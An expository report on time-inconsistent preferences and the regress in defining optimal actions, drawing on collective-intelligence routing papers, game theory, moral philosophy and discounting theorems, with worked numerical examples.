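# Time-inconsistent optimal actions and the regress in defining what is optimal at a given moment

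## The problem and where it was stated

Economists and decision theorists usually call an action optimal when no other action open to the agent would lead to a better result. But an action's result depends on what happens afterwards, including everything the agent and all other agents go on to do. If those later actions must also be optimal, nobody can judge the present action without knowing which later actions are optimal, and judging those requires looking at actions later still. This is the regress of optimality, and it is not obvious that it ever stops. A related difficulty, which economists call time inconsistency, arises when a plan that is best today is no longer best once its later steps come due, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

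David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center on ways of controlling large systems of learning machines, described the regress in a four-sentence footnote to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). In the main text, they point out that if a system's objective may differ from one moment to the next, what is optimal at one moment can conflict with what is optimal at another. They add in the footnote that such conflicts are especially troublesome when they interfere with defining an "optimal" set of actions at a particular time t. The effects of the actions at t depend on the actions that follow, and if those later actions are to be optimal too, they depend on their own futures. Wolpert and Tumer call this a "potentially infinite regress".

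### Many learning agents and one world utility

In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) study what they call a collective intelligence, or COIN. A COIN is a large collection of computing processes that affect one another, with little or no central communication or control, together with a function that scores the collection's possible histories. Candidates include satellite constellations, air traffic and power grids. The most concrete case is a data network, where an agent on each router decides which links to use for the packets of data that reach it.

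The agents use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which an agent acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in future. A reward is a number that arrives at some moment; for a router, it might be the negative of the delay of the packets it has just sent. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, for instance "use the northern link unless more than fifty packets are waiting there". Because rewards arrive at different times, the agent also needs to weigh sooner ones against later ones. Discounting does this by giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. If each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1 now.

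The engineers choose what each agent is rewarded for and let the agents learn their own policies. Agents that each do well by their own rewards may still do badly as a group, so the engineers also need a score for the group. Wolpert and Tumer call this score the world utility, G. It assigns one number to each worldline, which is the complete history of the system, including the state of every agent at every time, past and future.

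They treat the system as deterministic, so a worldline has no branches. When they write of an agent "choosing" something, they mean a comparison between two worldlines. Suppose a router can send its noon traffic east or west. To find out which is better, the designer takes the history up to noon, adds everything that would follow from sending the traffic east, does the same for west, and compares the two values of G. What follows includes the later actions of every agent in the network, so a designer who does not know those actions cannot fill in the worldlines or compare them.

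Besides G, each agent has a personal utility at each time, and this utility may change as time passes. The change can be drastic: an agent's goal may be stored in its computer's memory as a string of bits, and running the system may rewrite those bits and give the agent a different goal. The change is mild in the routing paper, where an agent's utility at time τ is the sum R(τ) + R(τ+1) + R(τ+2) and so on, with R(t) the reward at time t. At each time step, the only change is that the oldest term drops out.

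The agents' utilities may have a time index but G may not, because the designers must be able to say, before they start work, which of any two worldlines they prefer. Otherwise they have no well-defined task. A designer who prefers network A's history to network B's at nine o'clock and B's to A's at ten cannot say what would count as success. Wolpert and Tumer add that standard reinforcement learning meets this requirement even though it sums discounted rewards from the present moment on, because it ranks futures exactly as a certain time-independent objective does.

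An individual agent is another matter. If its goal keeps changing in an inconsistent way, the agent will grow "confused", as they put it, and from the designers' point of view there is nothing wrong with that in advance. Confusion in one component might even improve the performance of the whole, in which case the designers would want to cause it. (For simplicity they still keep the personal utilities constant through most of the paper.)

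This answer works for an engineer, who stands outside the system, can score its whole history, and can treat an agent's changes of goal as one more fact about how the system works. It is of little use to anyone else. A person deciding what to do this afternoon and a government setting this year's taxes don't have that outside position. For them, it is still an open question which moment's objective should count and what they may assume about their own later choices.

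Time plays a smaller role in the later theory, Wolpert's *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (2003). Its world utility ranks abstract "worldpoints", which may or may not include a time variable, and the detailed treatment of multi-step games is in an appendix.

### Conflict and regress

The 1999 passage conflates two difficulties, conflict and regress, and most of what follows depends on distinguishing them. Conflict occurs when the objectives in force at two different moments rank the same two futures in opposite orders. Regress occurs because "optimal now" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the continuation, which is everything that all agents will do after the present action. Specifying that they will do whatever is optimal only postpones the problem, because "optimal" must then be defined at the later date.

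The objectives at two moments can conflict without any regress. In load balancing, all the routers at a given moment choose the routes that minimise the total cost of the traffic they are routing at that moment. Suppose that sending the noon traffic east costs 10 and sending it west costs 12, but that the eastern route leaves a backlog which adds 5 to the cost of the one o'clock traffic. The noon objective counts only noon traffic, so east is optimal at noon whatever the routers do at one o'clock. The one o'clock objective is better served by sending the noon traffic west. The two objectives conflict, but we can tell which route is better under each without working out what the routers will do later. Wolpert and Tumer prove that load balancing can fail to minimise cost averaged over time because of this kind of side effect on future traffic.

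Regress can also occur without conflict, though the example has to be more artificial. Imagine an agent that sets a switch to left or right once a day, forever. Its only goal is a worldline with as few mismatches as possible between one day's setting and the next. The goal is the same at every moment, so there is no conflict. Left is optimal on the first day if and only if the agent will choose left on the second. But what the agent should do on the second day depends in turn on the third, and there is no last day to start from.

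The regress causes no problem in this example for a single agent that can choose between complete worldlines and keep to a plan. The worldline with left on every day contains no mismatch, and neither does the one with right on every day, so the agent should pick one of the two and keep to it. But if two agents with the same fixed objective take alternate days and cannot communicate, neither can pick a worldline, because each controls only half of it. The first agent's best setting then again depends on what the second will do.

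A time-independent objective removes conflict by construction, but it does not by itself specify what an agent should do when part of the worldline will depend on the actions of other agents or its own later self. Wolpert and Tumer's measure of an agent's performance avoids this difficulty by taking the later actions from the system's dynamics, whether or not those actions are optimal.

Their wording helps explain how the two problems became mixed up. The same footnote appears in *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), an earlier version of the paper dated April 1, 1999. That version requires only that the later actions be optimal, and it describes the result as a "potentially inconsistent infinite regress". The revised version requires them to be optimal "according to their world-utility" and describes a regress of "differing stipulations". Apart from the word "inconsistent",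 the April reasoning would hold under one fixed objective, as it does for the switch. The revised sentence covers a worse case, in which the regress never ends and the standard for judging actions may also change at each step.

Economists had studied this problem for decades. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who makes the best plan for the future and later reconsiders it. Except under a special form of discounting, the person does not keep to the plan. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that governments face the same inconsistency even when there is a single agreed social objective, because people act today on what they expect the government to do later.

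### Best responses and equilibria

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals." Much of the later literature follows him and treats each self, meaning one agent at one moment, as a separate decision-maker. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers choose, then applies to a single person's life. This report uses three of its terms from the start.

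A best response is a choice that does at least as well as any alternative, given what the others do. In an example from Wolpert and Tumer, two routers each have one packet to send. They share a link with a total cost of x³ when x packets use it, so one packet costs 1 and two packets cost 8 between them. Each router also has its own second link, on which a single packet costs 2. If the other router stays off the shared link, the best response is to use it, at a cost of 1. If the other router uses the shared link, the best response is to stay off it, at a cost of 2, because sharing would cost each router half of 8, or 4. The definition takes the other router's choice as given, whether or not that choice is sensible, so the concept involves no regress. Once the continuation is fixed, by whatever means, the best response to it can be calculated.

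In a Nash equilibrium, every decision-maker's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy, like a policy, is a rule that covers every situation in which its owner might have to choose. The routers are in a Nash equilibrium when one uses the shared link and the other uses its own link, with costs of 1 and 2, but not when both use the shared link, because either could then lower its cost by leaving. To test for an equilibrium, one proposes a complete set of strategies and checks whether each is a best response to the others, rather than following a chain of definitions forward in time.

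The drawback is that several sets may pass the check. The two routers could swap places and still be in equilibrium. In the switch example, if each day's self counts as a separate player, left for ever and right for ever are both equilibria. The check can show that today's setting fits the rest, but it doesn't identify a single optimal setting.

Nash equilibrium has another weakness, which matters more when decisions come one after another. Consider a firm that has a market to itself and earns 10. A rival may enter or stay out, and earns nothing if it stays out. If it enters, the firm can either share the market, which gives each of them 4, or start a price war, in which each loses 1. Suppose the firm's strategy is to start a price war if the rival enters, and the rival's strategy is to stay out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the rival would lose 1 by entering, and the firm earns 10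 without having to carry out its threat. Yet if the rival did enter, the firm would lose 1 by starting a price war when it could earn 4 by sharing the market. The equilibrium therefore depends on a later action that would not be optimal if the time came to take it.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out. It requires each decision-maker's choice to be the best response to the others' strategies after every history, including histories that the strategies will prevent. In the entry example, the firm must share the market if the rival enters, so the rival enters. This comes much closer to the requirement in the 1999 footnote, since later actions must now be optimal as well as the present one. The requirement is easy to meet here because the firm decides last, so the value of its decision doesn't depend on any later action.

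## Why an action's value depends on what is done later

Most decision-makers, unlike the firm in the entry example, act in the middle of a sequence, so the value of what they do now depends on later choices. Reinforcement learning has a standard notation for this. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field's theory, considers an agent that acts at steps 1 to H. At step h the agent is in a state s, meaning the situation as it stands, and takes an action a. The value of that action is Q^π(s, a), where π is the policy the agent will follow from the next step on:

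Q^π(s, a) = reward for a at step h + expected sum of the rewards from step h+1 to step H under π

"Expected" means a probability-weighted average, since the same action may lead to different states. The action a need not be the one π would choose, because π is followed only afterwards. If π changes, the value of a can change even though the state and the immediate reward stay the same.

The survey also defines the highest value that Q^π(s, a) can reach under any policy, written here as Q^max(s, a). When people say "the value" of a move, they usually mean something like Q^max. Suppose a queen sacrifice wins a chess game by force, but only if the player follows it with ten exact moves. The sacrifice is the best move according to Q^max, but a beginner who will miss the third of those moves loses a queen by playing it. Q^max therefore also assumes a particular continuation, which is the best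 possible play.

### Three generations and a store of grain

Suppose generation 1 has 4 units of grain, which it can eat or plant. Planting gives generation 2 6 units, which it can also eat or plant. If generation 2 plants, generation 3 has 9 units to eat. Each generation values a unit eaten by any later generation half as much as a unit it eats itself, however far off that generation is. Each generation values the three possible histories as follows.

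| History | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 eats | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Generation 1 plants, generation 2 eats | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Both plant | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Whether generation 1 does better by planting or eating depends on what generation 2 will do. Eating is worth 4 to generation 1, while planting is worth 3 if generation 2 will eat and 4.5 if generation 2 will plant. Once generation 2 has the grain, it gets 6 from eating and 4.5 from planting, so it will eat. Generation 1 can work this out, so it eats the grain itself, even though all three generations would have preferred that generations 1 and 2 both plant.

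The problem can disappear if the generations care more or less about their successors. At a weight of 0.8, generation 2 plants because it values planting at 7.2 and eating at 6. Generation 1 also plants, even if it expects generation 2 to eat, because 0.8 × 6 is 4.8, which is more than the 4 it gets from eating. Generation 1's best action depends on what generation 2 does only when the weight is between 4/9 and 2/3. Regardless of what generation 2 does, generation 1 eats if the weight is below 4/9 and plants if it is above 2/3.

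*On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) studies a richer version of this problem, in which each generation chooses how much to save and cares less about later generations than about itself.

### The regress as a recursion

The reasoning in the grain example has a general form:

best(t) = F(best(t+1), best(t+2), …)

best(t) is a rule that gives the optimal action at time t in every situation that could arise. Given the rules for all later times, F selects the action available at t whose consequences are best by the objective in force at t. If objectives change over time, F changes with them. In the grain example, best(3) is to eat, best(2) follows from best(3), and best(1) follows from both. The definition isn't circular, since each rule depends only on rules for later times, but the chain of dependence may never end.

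The recursion causes no problem if it reaches a base case. The survey provides one by setting all values after step H to zero, so only the immediate reward counts at the last step. One can then work backward from that step, a method game theorists call backward induction.

The regress can also be harmless without a last step, if distant rewards matter little enough. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step. The discounted rewards from the fifty-first onwards then add up to at most 0.9⁵⁰ ÷ 0.1, or about 0.05. If the agent plans only for the first fifty rewards and one action comes out ahead of another by more than that, later rewards cannot reverse the ranking.

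This argument depends on the later selves sharing the present self's objective. Then a distant event can change tomorrow's choice only when tomorrow's options are nearly tied, and a near tie for tomorrow's self is also a near tie for today's. If their objectives differ, options that are nearly tied for tomorrow's self can differ greatly in value for today's. At a weight of 0.66, generation 2 is almost indifferent between eating, worth 6, and planting, worth 5.94. For generation 1, these choices are worth 3.96 and 5.94. A tiny change in generation 2's prospects could therefore switch its choice and make a difference of almost 2 to generation 1.

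Effects of this kind need not fade over a long chain. Suppose that each day's self in the daily switch example from the previous section now wants only that tomorrow's setting differ from its own. The self on the last day has no tomorrow and prefers left. The self on the day before therefore chooses right, the one before that chooses left, and so on back to the first day. The first setting is right with ten days and left with eleven. Although no self cares about anything beyond tomorrow, adding a day at the end always reverses the first choice, so that choice doesn't settle as the number of days grows. If there is no last day, there is no final choice to work backward from, as with the original switch.

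The regress of optimality resembles two others. In the regress of beliefs about beliefs, what I should do depends on what I expect you to do, which depends on what you expect me to do, and so on. This can happen when two people act once, at the same moment, with no future to consider. In the regress of deliberation, an agent should decide how long to think because thinking takes time and effort, but that decision also takes thought. The regress of optimality would remain even if everyone's beliefs were common knowledge and thinking took no time or effort.

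### Planning the whole sequence or taking the future as it will be

There are at least four ways to specify what is done later. One can optimise the whole sequence of actions jointly, use the system's actual future behaviour, predict that later agents will optimise, or ignore the future. Only the third leads to the regress, because it defines an optimal action now in terms of optimal actions later.

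Joint optimisation compares complete sequences and recommends the first action of the best one. For the grain, it recommends planting, because the sequence that generation 1 values most, at 4.5, begins with planting. But generation 1 doesn't control the second step. If it plants and generation 2 eats, generation 1 gets 3, which is worse than if it had not planted.

Moral philosophers have debated this for cases where the later acts are the agent's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the standard example, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't review it,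 the student will get no offer. In fact, if she agreed, she wouldn't review it. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform over her life. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would.

The debate grew out of a dispute over whether utilitarianism is coherent. Some philosophers had suggested that in the best sequence of acts, each act is also the best one available at its time. Harold Zellner replied in 1972 with the case of Tom, who would do the most good by driving to campus and teaching, but would skip his class if he got there. So Tom does more good by staying away and lending his car to a couple for a date. Driving to campus is the first act of the best sequence, but it isn't the best act at its time, because Tom would not go on to teach.

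Actualism has the uncomfortable consequence that Procrastinate escapes a duty she could perform merely because she would freely neglect it. This may be a good reason to reject actualism as an account of what people owe one another. But it is hard to fault as an account of what an action is worth, because the student will have no job if Procrastinate agrees.

Both camps write as if there were a fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* proposes an alternative that allows for an open future. Uncertainty is easy to add to the grain example. If generation 1 assigns probability p to generation 2 planting, then planting is worth 3 + 1.5p, which exceeds 4 when p is above two thirds.

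### Measuring performance against the actual future

Wolpert and Tumer use the word "intelligence" for their measure of an agent's performance, which takes later actions from the system's own dynamics. To calculate it for an agent at time 0, keep everything that happened before time 0 and hold every other agent's state at that moment fixed. Replace the agent's own state with an alternative, run the system forward, and score the resulting worldline. Then do the same for every other alternative. The agent's intelligence is the fraction of alternatives that score no higher than what it actually did:

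ε(ζ) = ∫ Θ[U(ζ) − U(ζ_past • C(ζ′))] dμ(ζ′)

In this formula, ζ is the actual worldline, U is the utility function, and ζ_past is the part of ζ before time 0. ζ′ is the state of the system at time 0 with only the agent's part altered, C(ζ′) is everything that follows from that state, and the dot joins that future to ζ_past. Θ equals 1 if the quantity in the brackets is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The weights μ on the alternatives add up to 1.

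Suppose a router has five links and U is minus the total delay. The link it uses gives U = −40, and the other four would have given −35, −50, −60 and −70. If all five count equally, the router's intelligence is 0.8, because four of the five values, including its own, are no better than −40. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, describe intelligence as a percentile and point out that agents are in a Nash equilibrium when each has an intelligence of 1.

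In this measure, C includes the agents' learning algorithms, so later agents may respond differently to different alternatives rather than follow a fixed list of actions. For example, generation 2 can plant only if generation 1 has left it some grain. Generation 1's decision to eat has an intelligence of 1 if generation 2 would eat, but only 0.5 if generation 2 would plant, perhaps out of religious custom. An agent can get a perfect score even if later agents would waste everything it leaves them.

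The choice of μ also matters. Wolpert and Tumer note that it could cover only the actions an agent actively considers, but then every agent can score 1 while overlooking a better action. Their system is also deterministic, so an agent with exactly the same past could not have acted otherwise. They accept that the comparison may therefore involve worldlines that the system's laws rule out.

There is also a practical difficulty, because someone has to work out what would have followed from actions that nobody took. Wolpert and Lawson face the same problem in computing rewards for agents, and they note that running a system again from altered starting conditions often takes a lot of resources. For systems with linear dynamics, they show how to calculate what would have happened from the actual history.

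### Predicting later agents as optimisers

The solution to the grain example assumed that generation 2 would do what was best by its own standards. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) generalize this requirement in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They call a policy optimal and time consistent if, after every possible history, it picks the action with the highest value given that the same policy will govern all later steps. The definition therefore uses the policy both as the thing being judged and as the rule for later actions. To end the regress, they give the agent a fixed lifetime and ignore everything that happens afterwards.

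Everitt and colleagues regard time inconsistency as "an artifact of bad planning", because an inconsistent agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. This would describe generation 1 if it planted, wrongly expecting generation 2 to plant too. But predicting correctly does not settle the disagreement between the two generations. Generation 1 predicts correctly, eats, and gets 4, even though a continuation worth 4.5 was physically possible.

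Later actions can matter to an agent as evidence as well as for their effects. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and gives them uncomfortable symptoms, so petting a kitten is evidence of infection. An agent that doesn't know whether it is infected could treat only its next action as evidence, or its whole future policy. If it uses the whole policy, a plan to pet kittens next week already raises its estimate of the chance that it is infected, which lowers the value it expects from today's action.

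### Ignoring the future

If an agent counts only the present reward, the value of its action doesn't depend on what is done later. Generation 1 would then eat the grain even in the version where both generations otherwise plant, because eating gives it 4 now and planting gives it nothing now.

Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009) use this assumption in *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game* to explain what psychologists call the matching law. In laboratory experiments, animals and people who choose repeatedly between options often divide their choices so that the average reward per choice is the same for every option they use. This is puzzling because matching generally doesn't maximise the total reward.

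The model treats a single subject's choices as a game among a sequence of selves. Each self discounts the future completely and knows nothing about the current state of the world, including what earlier selves chose. Loewenstein and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium in which every self chooses at random with the same probabilities. If long-run averages are well behaved, those probabilities satisfy the matching law.

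A model of addiction illustrates the result. Let p be the fraction of recent days on which a person took a drug. Taking the drug today gives a reward of 0.9 − 0.7p and not taking it gives 0.5 − 0.2p, so past use lowers both rewards, but it lowers the reward from the drug faster. The two rewards are equal at p = 0.8, where each is 0.34, and this is the equilibrium. The average reward is highest at p = 0.2, where it is 0.52. But at that point the drug gives 0.76 today and abstaining gives 0.46, so any self that ignores the future will take the drug. When each self does what is best for itself, they all end up worse off, with an average reward of 0.34 instead of 0.52.

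The selves' rewards depend on earlier choices that they cannot observe, so they still need an equilibrium even though they don't need to know what will happen later. Ignoring the future does no harm when today's choice has no effect on later rewards, as with two gambling machines whose odds never change. In that case, the only equilibrium is to always play the better machine.

Loewenstein and colleagues warn against reading the assumptions as literal psychology, since people do remember their choices and care about what happens next. They suggest that people may behave as if they ignored the future because it is so hard to learn how the future depends on the present. In one experiment, the rewards depended on the last forty choices between two options, which gives about a trillion possible histories. When experimenters told subjects how past choices might affect later rewards, the subjects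 moved towards the choices that maximise the total reward. Similarly, in the model, taking the drug with probability 0.2 becomes an equilibrium if each self counts all future rewards as fully as its own.

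## When an agent's objectives at different times agree

In the grain example, generation 1 could not get its best outcome because generation 2 ranked the remaining histories differently. For an agent that adds up discounted rewards, objectives at different times agree exactly when the ratio between the weights on any two future dates does not change as time passes.

### Strotz's model

Strotz considers a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume between time 0 and time T and faces no uncertainty. At time τ, the person ranks consumption plans by

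Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt

Here C(t) is consumption at time t, and u is the satisfaction it gives at that moment. The discount function λ weights that satisfaction by how far t is from the present, τ, with λ(0) = 1. As τ moves forward, λ is measured from the new τ, but u at each date stays the same. Past consumption is fixed, so the person can only choose the plan from τ on.

Let m(t) be the marginal utility at time t, meaning the extra satisfaction from consuming slightly more at that time. In the best plan at time 0, λ(t)m(t) is the same at every date. Otherwise the person could gain by moving a little consumption from a date where it is low to one where it is high. So m must rise at the same proportional rate as λ falls:

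λ′(t)/λ(t) = −m′(t)/m(t)

If the person reconsiders at time τ, the same reasoning applies with the shifted discount function:

λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ) = −m′(t)/m(t)

If the old plan is still the best one, m is the same in both equations, so their left-hand sides must be equal for every τ up to t. Setting τ equal to t gives λ′(t)/λ(t) = λ′(0), a constant. The discount function must therefore change at the same proportional rate at every distance, and only functions of the form λ(t) = kᵗ do this. This is exponential discounting, the continuous-time version of geometric discounting.

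An example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, so the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 on the next three years, a person with 7 units plans to consume 4, 2 and 1. A year later, 3 units are left, the weights on the two remaining years are 1 and 1/2, and the person still wants to consume 2 and 1. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, a person with 11 units plans to consume 6, 3 and 2. A year later, 5 units are left and the weights are again 1 and 1/2, so the person now wants to consume 3.33 and 1.67 instead of 3 and 2, even though nothing has happened except that a year has passed.

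The result restricts the shape of the discount function but not the rate. A person who discounts by 50% a year is as consistent as one who doesn't discount at all. The result also holds well beyond this simple problem. Strotz lets satisfaction depend on many goods, and on past and future consumption, in any way, however complicated. His one condition is that the present date affects the problem only by shifting λ and fixing what is already past.

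### Distance and calendar date

Strotz might give extra weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because the date is near or because it is his birthday. Extra weight due to nearness will grow as the day approaches, while extra weight due to his birthday will be the same in January as on September 25.

In the model, u includes the value he places on his birthday and may depend on the date t in any way, while λ represents the effect of nearness. Only nearness can make him change his plans. He could value his birthday ten times as much as any other day and still be consistent. Strotz notes that economists had commonly overlooked this distinction because it makes no difference in theories that treat the present date as fixed.

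The distinction also explains Wolpert and Tumer's remark that standard reinforcement learning ranks futures as a time-independent objective does. An agent that discounts geometrically at time τ gives a reward at time t the weight γ^(t−τ), which equals γ^(−τ) × γᵗ. The factor γ^(−τ) is the same for every future reward, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and γᵗ depends only on the reward's calendar date, not on its distance from τ. The agent therefore ranks futures as if it used the same weights γᵗ at every time τ.

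### Weights that change with age

In Strotz's model, a person uses the same discount function throughout life. But children plan a few months ahead, while adults also think about retirement. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, therefore let the agent use a different set of discount weights at each time step.

Let d_k(t) be the weight that the agent at step k puts on a reward at step t. For a given k, these weights form the discount vector d_k. At step k, the agent values a policy by multiplying the expected reward at each remaining step by its weight and summing the results. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and may depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent can enjoy pizza less if it had pizza the night before.

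Lattimore and Hutter call a collection of discount vectors time-consistent if, in every possible environment, all of the vectors make the same policies optimal. They prove that this is true if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d_k(t) = α_k d_1(t) for every t ≥ k

In words, each vector must be a positive multiple of the first one over the steps that remain.

Proportional weights are enough. If d_k is α_k times d_1, then the value of every policy from step k on is α_k times what it would be under d_1. Since α_k is positive, the policies keep the same order, so the same ones are optimal.

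To prove the converse, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which disproportionate weights cause a disagreement. At step k, the agent chooses between a reward of r at step t₁ and a reward of 1 at a later step t₂. By the weights of step 1, the earlier reward is better if r is greater than d_1(t₂)/d_1(t₁). By the weights of step k, it is better if r is greater than d_k(t₂)/d_k(t₁). If the two vectors aren't proportional, these ratios differ for some pair of dates, and we can set r halfway between them. The agent at step 1 and the agent at step k then want different things. (Weights of zero need a separate argument. If only one of the vectors gives zero weight to some date, then one self doesn't care whether it gets a reward on that date and the other does.)

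Suppose a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). At step 1, the weights on steps 2 and 3 are 1/2 and 1/3, so the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one is 2/3. At step 2, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the ratio is 1/2. If the agent can choose between a reward of 0.6 at step 2 and a reward of 1 at step 3, these are worth 0.3 and 0.33 at step 1, so it plans to wait. At step 2 they are worth 0.6 and 0.5, so it takes the 0.6.

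The words "in every possible environment" make this test strict. An agent whose weights fail it may still never change a plan, if it never faces a choice on which its objectives at different times conflict.

Strotz's result follows in a few lines. Under sliding discounting, the agent at step 2 gives step t + 1 the weight that the agent at step 1 gave step t, because both are the same distance away:

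d_2(t+1) = d_1(t)

If the weights are also consistent, then

d_2(t+1) = α_2 d_1(t+1)

Combining the two gives d_1(t+1) = d_1(t)/α_2. Each weight is the same fraction of the one before it, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α_2. In the limiting case γ = 1, there is no discounting.

If the weights don't have to slide, any list of weights is consistent, provided the agent attaches them to calendar dates and keeps them. The table covers the kinds of discounting that Lattimore and Hutter discuss.

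| Discounting | Weight at step k on a reward at step t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | No |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |
| Geometric | γ^(t−k) | Yes |
| Power | t^(−β), with β > 1 | Yes |
| None | 1 | Yes |

Hyperbolic discounting is popular because it fits a common pattern in surveys. Many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks. Geometric discounting can represent a fixed interest rate or a constant probability of dying at each step. Without discounting, there are no weights to choose, but the sum of rewards may be infinite, so this only works in environments where the rewards still to come eventually shrink to nothing.

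Under power discounting, an agent can become more patient with age without ever changing its plans. If β is 2, the agent at step 1 values a reward at the next step a quarter as much as one now. By step 10, it values the next step's reward 83% as much as the present one. But the agent at step 1 had already given steps 10 and 11 the weights 1/100 and 1/121, which are in the same ratio, so it agrees with its later self about how to trade off rewards at those steps.

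### Postponing a reward forever

The constant horizon and the fixed lifetime both count some rewards in full and ignore the rest, but a constant horizon moves forward as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent with a constant horizon gets no reward at all as a result.

At each step, the agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or collect a reward, after which it gets nothing more. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, 4/5 at the fourth, and so on. Suppose the agent has a constant horizon of H = 2, so it counts only the rewards at the present step and the next one.

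At the first step, the agent can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to collect at the second step. At the second step, it can collect 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. This happens at every step because the next reward is always a little larger. The agent never collects anything, even though it always follows the plan that is best by its current objective.

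At the first step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 assigns a value of 0.5 to collecting immediately, 0.6 to collecting at the second step, 0.6075 at the third and 0.583 at the fourth, so it plans to collect at the third. When it gets there, collecting is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it collects as planned. An agent that cares equally about the first ten steps and not at all about later ones waits until the tenth and collects 10/11.

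Constant horizons are common in practice. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, then search the same number ahead again after each move. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, and suggest this is because few games reward delay the way their example does.

### When the objectives almost agree

Few agents will have weights that are exactly proportional, if only because computers round numbers. Lattimore and Hutter show that small departures cause small losses. They measure the loss by the first self's weights, as the difference between the value of its best plan and the value of what happens when the agent makes a new plan at every step and follows only its first action. The loss satisfies

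loss ≤ ε + Δ(d_1, d_2) + Δ(d_2, d_3) + … + Δ(d_(t−1), d_t)

Here Δ(d_k, d_(k+1)) is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors from step k + 1 onwards. Step t is late enough that everything from then on is worth at most ε to the first self, whatever the agent does.

The proof uses the fact that a new plan is at least as good as the old one by the new weights. It may be worse by the old weights, but only by as much as the weights have changed, because no reward is greater than 1. These possible losses add up from step to step.

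The theorem shows that an agent that replans with a limited horizon can lose little. Suppose the earlier agent, which discounts by 0.9 per step and plans only for the next fifty rewards, now makes a new plan at every step. Cutting off the weights makes it inconsistent, for the same reason as in the postponement example. But its loss is bounded below 0.06 however many times it replans, while a reward of 1 at every step would be worth about 10.

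The bound is useless when the weights change a lot. In the postponement example, the two-step agent's weights change by a total of 1 at each step, and the bound is 2. The first self could not lose more than that anyway, since it counts only two rewards of at most 1 each. It actually loses the 2/3 it planned to collect. In general, the bound cannot be much improved. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which each self ignores the reward at its own step but cares about those that follow. Every self puts off entering a high-reward path until the next step, and the first self's loss is almost equal to the bound.

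The theorem has other limits. It concerns only the first self's loss, so a later self may do much worse by its own standards. It assumes that the selves value the same rewards and differ only in how they weight them, so it doesn't cover an agent that comes to want different things. It also assumes that each self expects later selves to follow its plan. An agent that instead predicts its later choices needs an equilibrium among its selves, which Lattimore and Hutter treat separately.

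The distances also depend on how the weights are scaled. Geometric weights of γ^(t−k) are consistent, but the vectors differ from one step to the next, so the bound is above zero. Writing the same preferences as γᵗ makes the differences zero. To get a useful bound, one should first scale the vectors to match as closely as possible.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Surveys like the one about $20 and $50 ask people on a single day about choices nearer and further in the future. Researchers often infer that people who give such answers will go back on their plans. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) shows that this inference needs another assumption. Halevy separates three properties of preferences between dated payments.

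- **Stationarity:** on any given day, moving both payments equally far into the future doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- **Time invariance:** the person's preferences depend only on how far away the payments are, and not on the date when the person is asked.
- **Time consistency:** the person's preference between two payments on fixed dates doesn't change as those dates approach.

Any two of these imply the third. Suppose that today I am indifferent between $100 now and $104 in a week. If my preferences are time-invariant, then in four weeks I will be indifferent between $100 then and $104 a week later. If I am also time-consistent, I must be indifferent today between $100 in four weeks and $104 in five, as stationarity requires. The other two cases work the same way.

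Sliding discounting is time-invariant by definition, so it is consistent exactly when it is stationary. Power discounting is consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant. A person who discounts geometrically, but by a factor of 0.9 a week this month and 0.8 a week next month, is stationary on any given day but still changes plans, which a survey conducted on one day could not detect.

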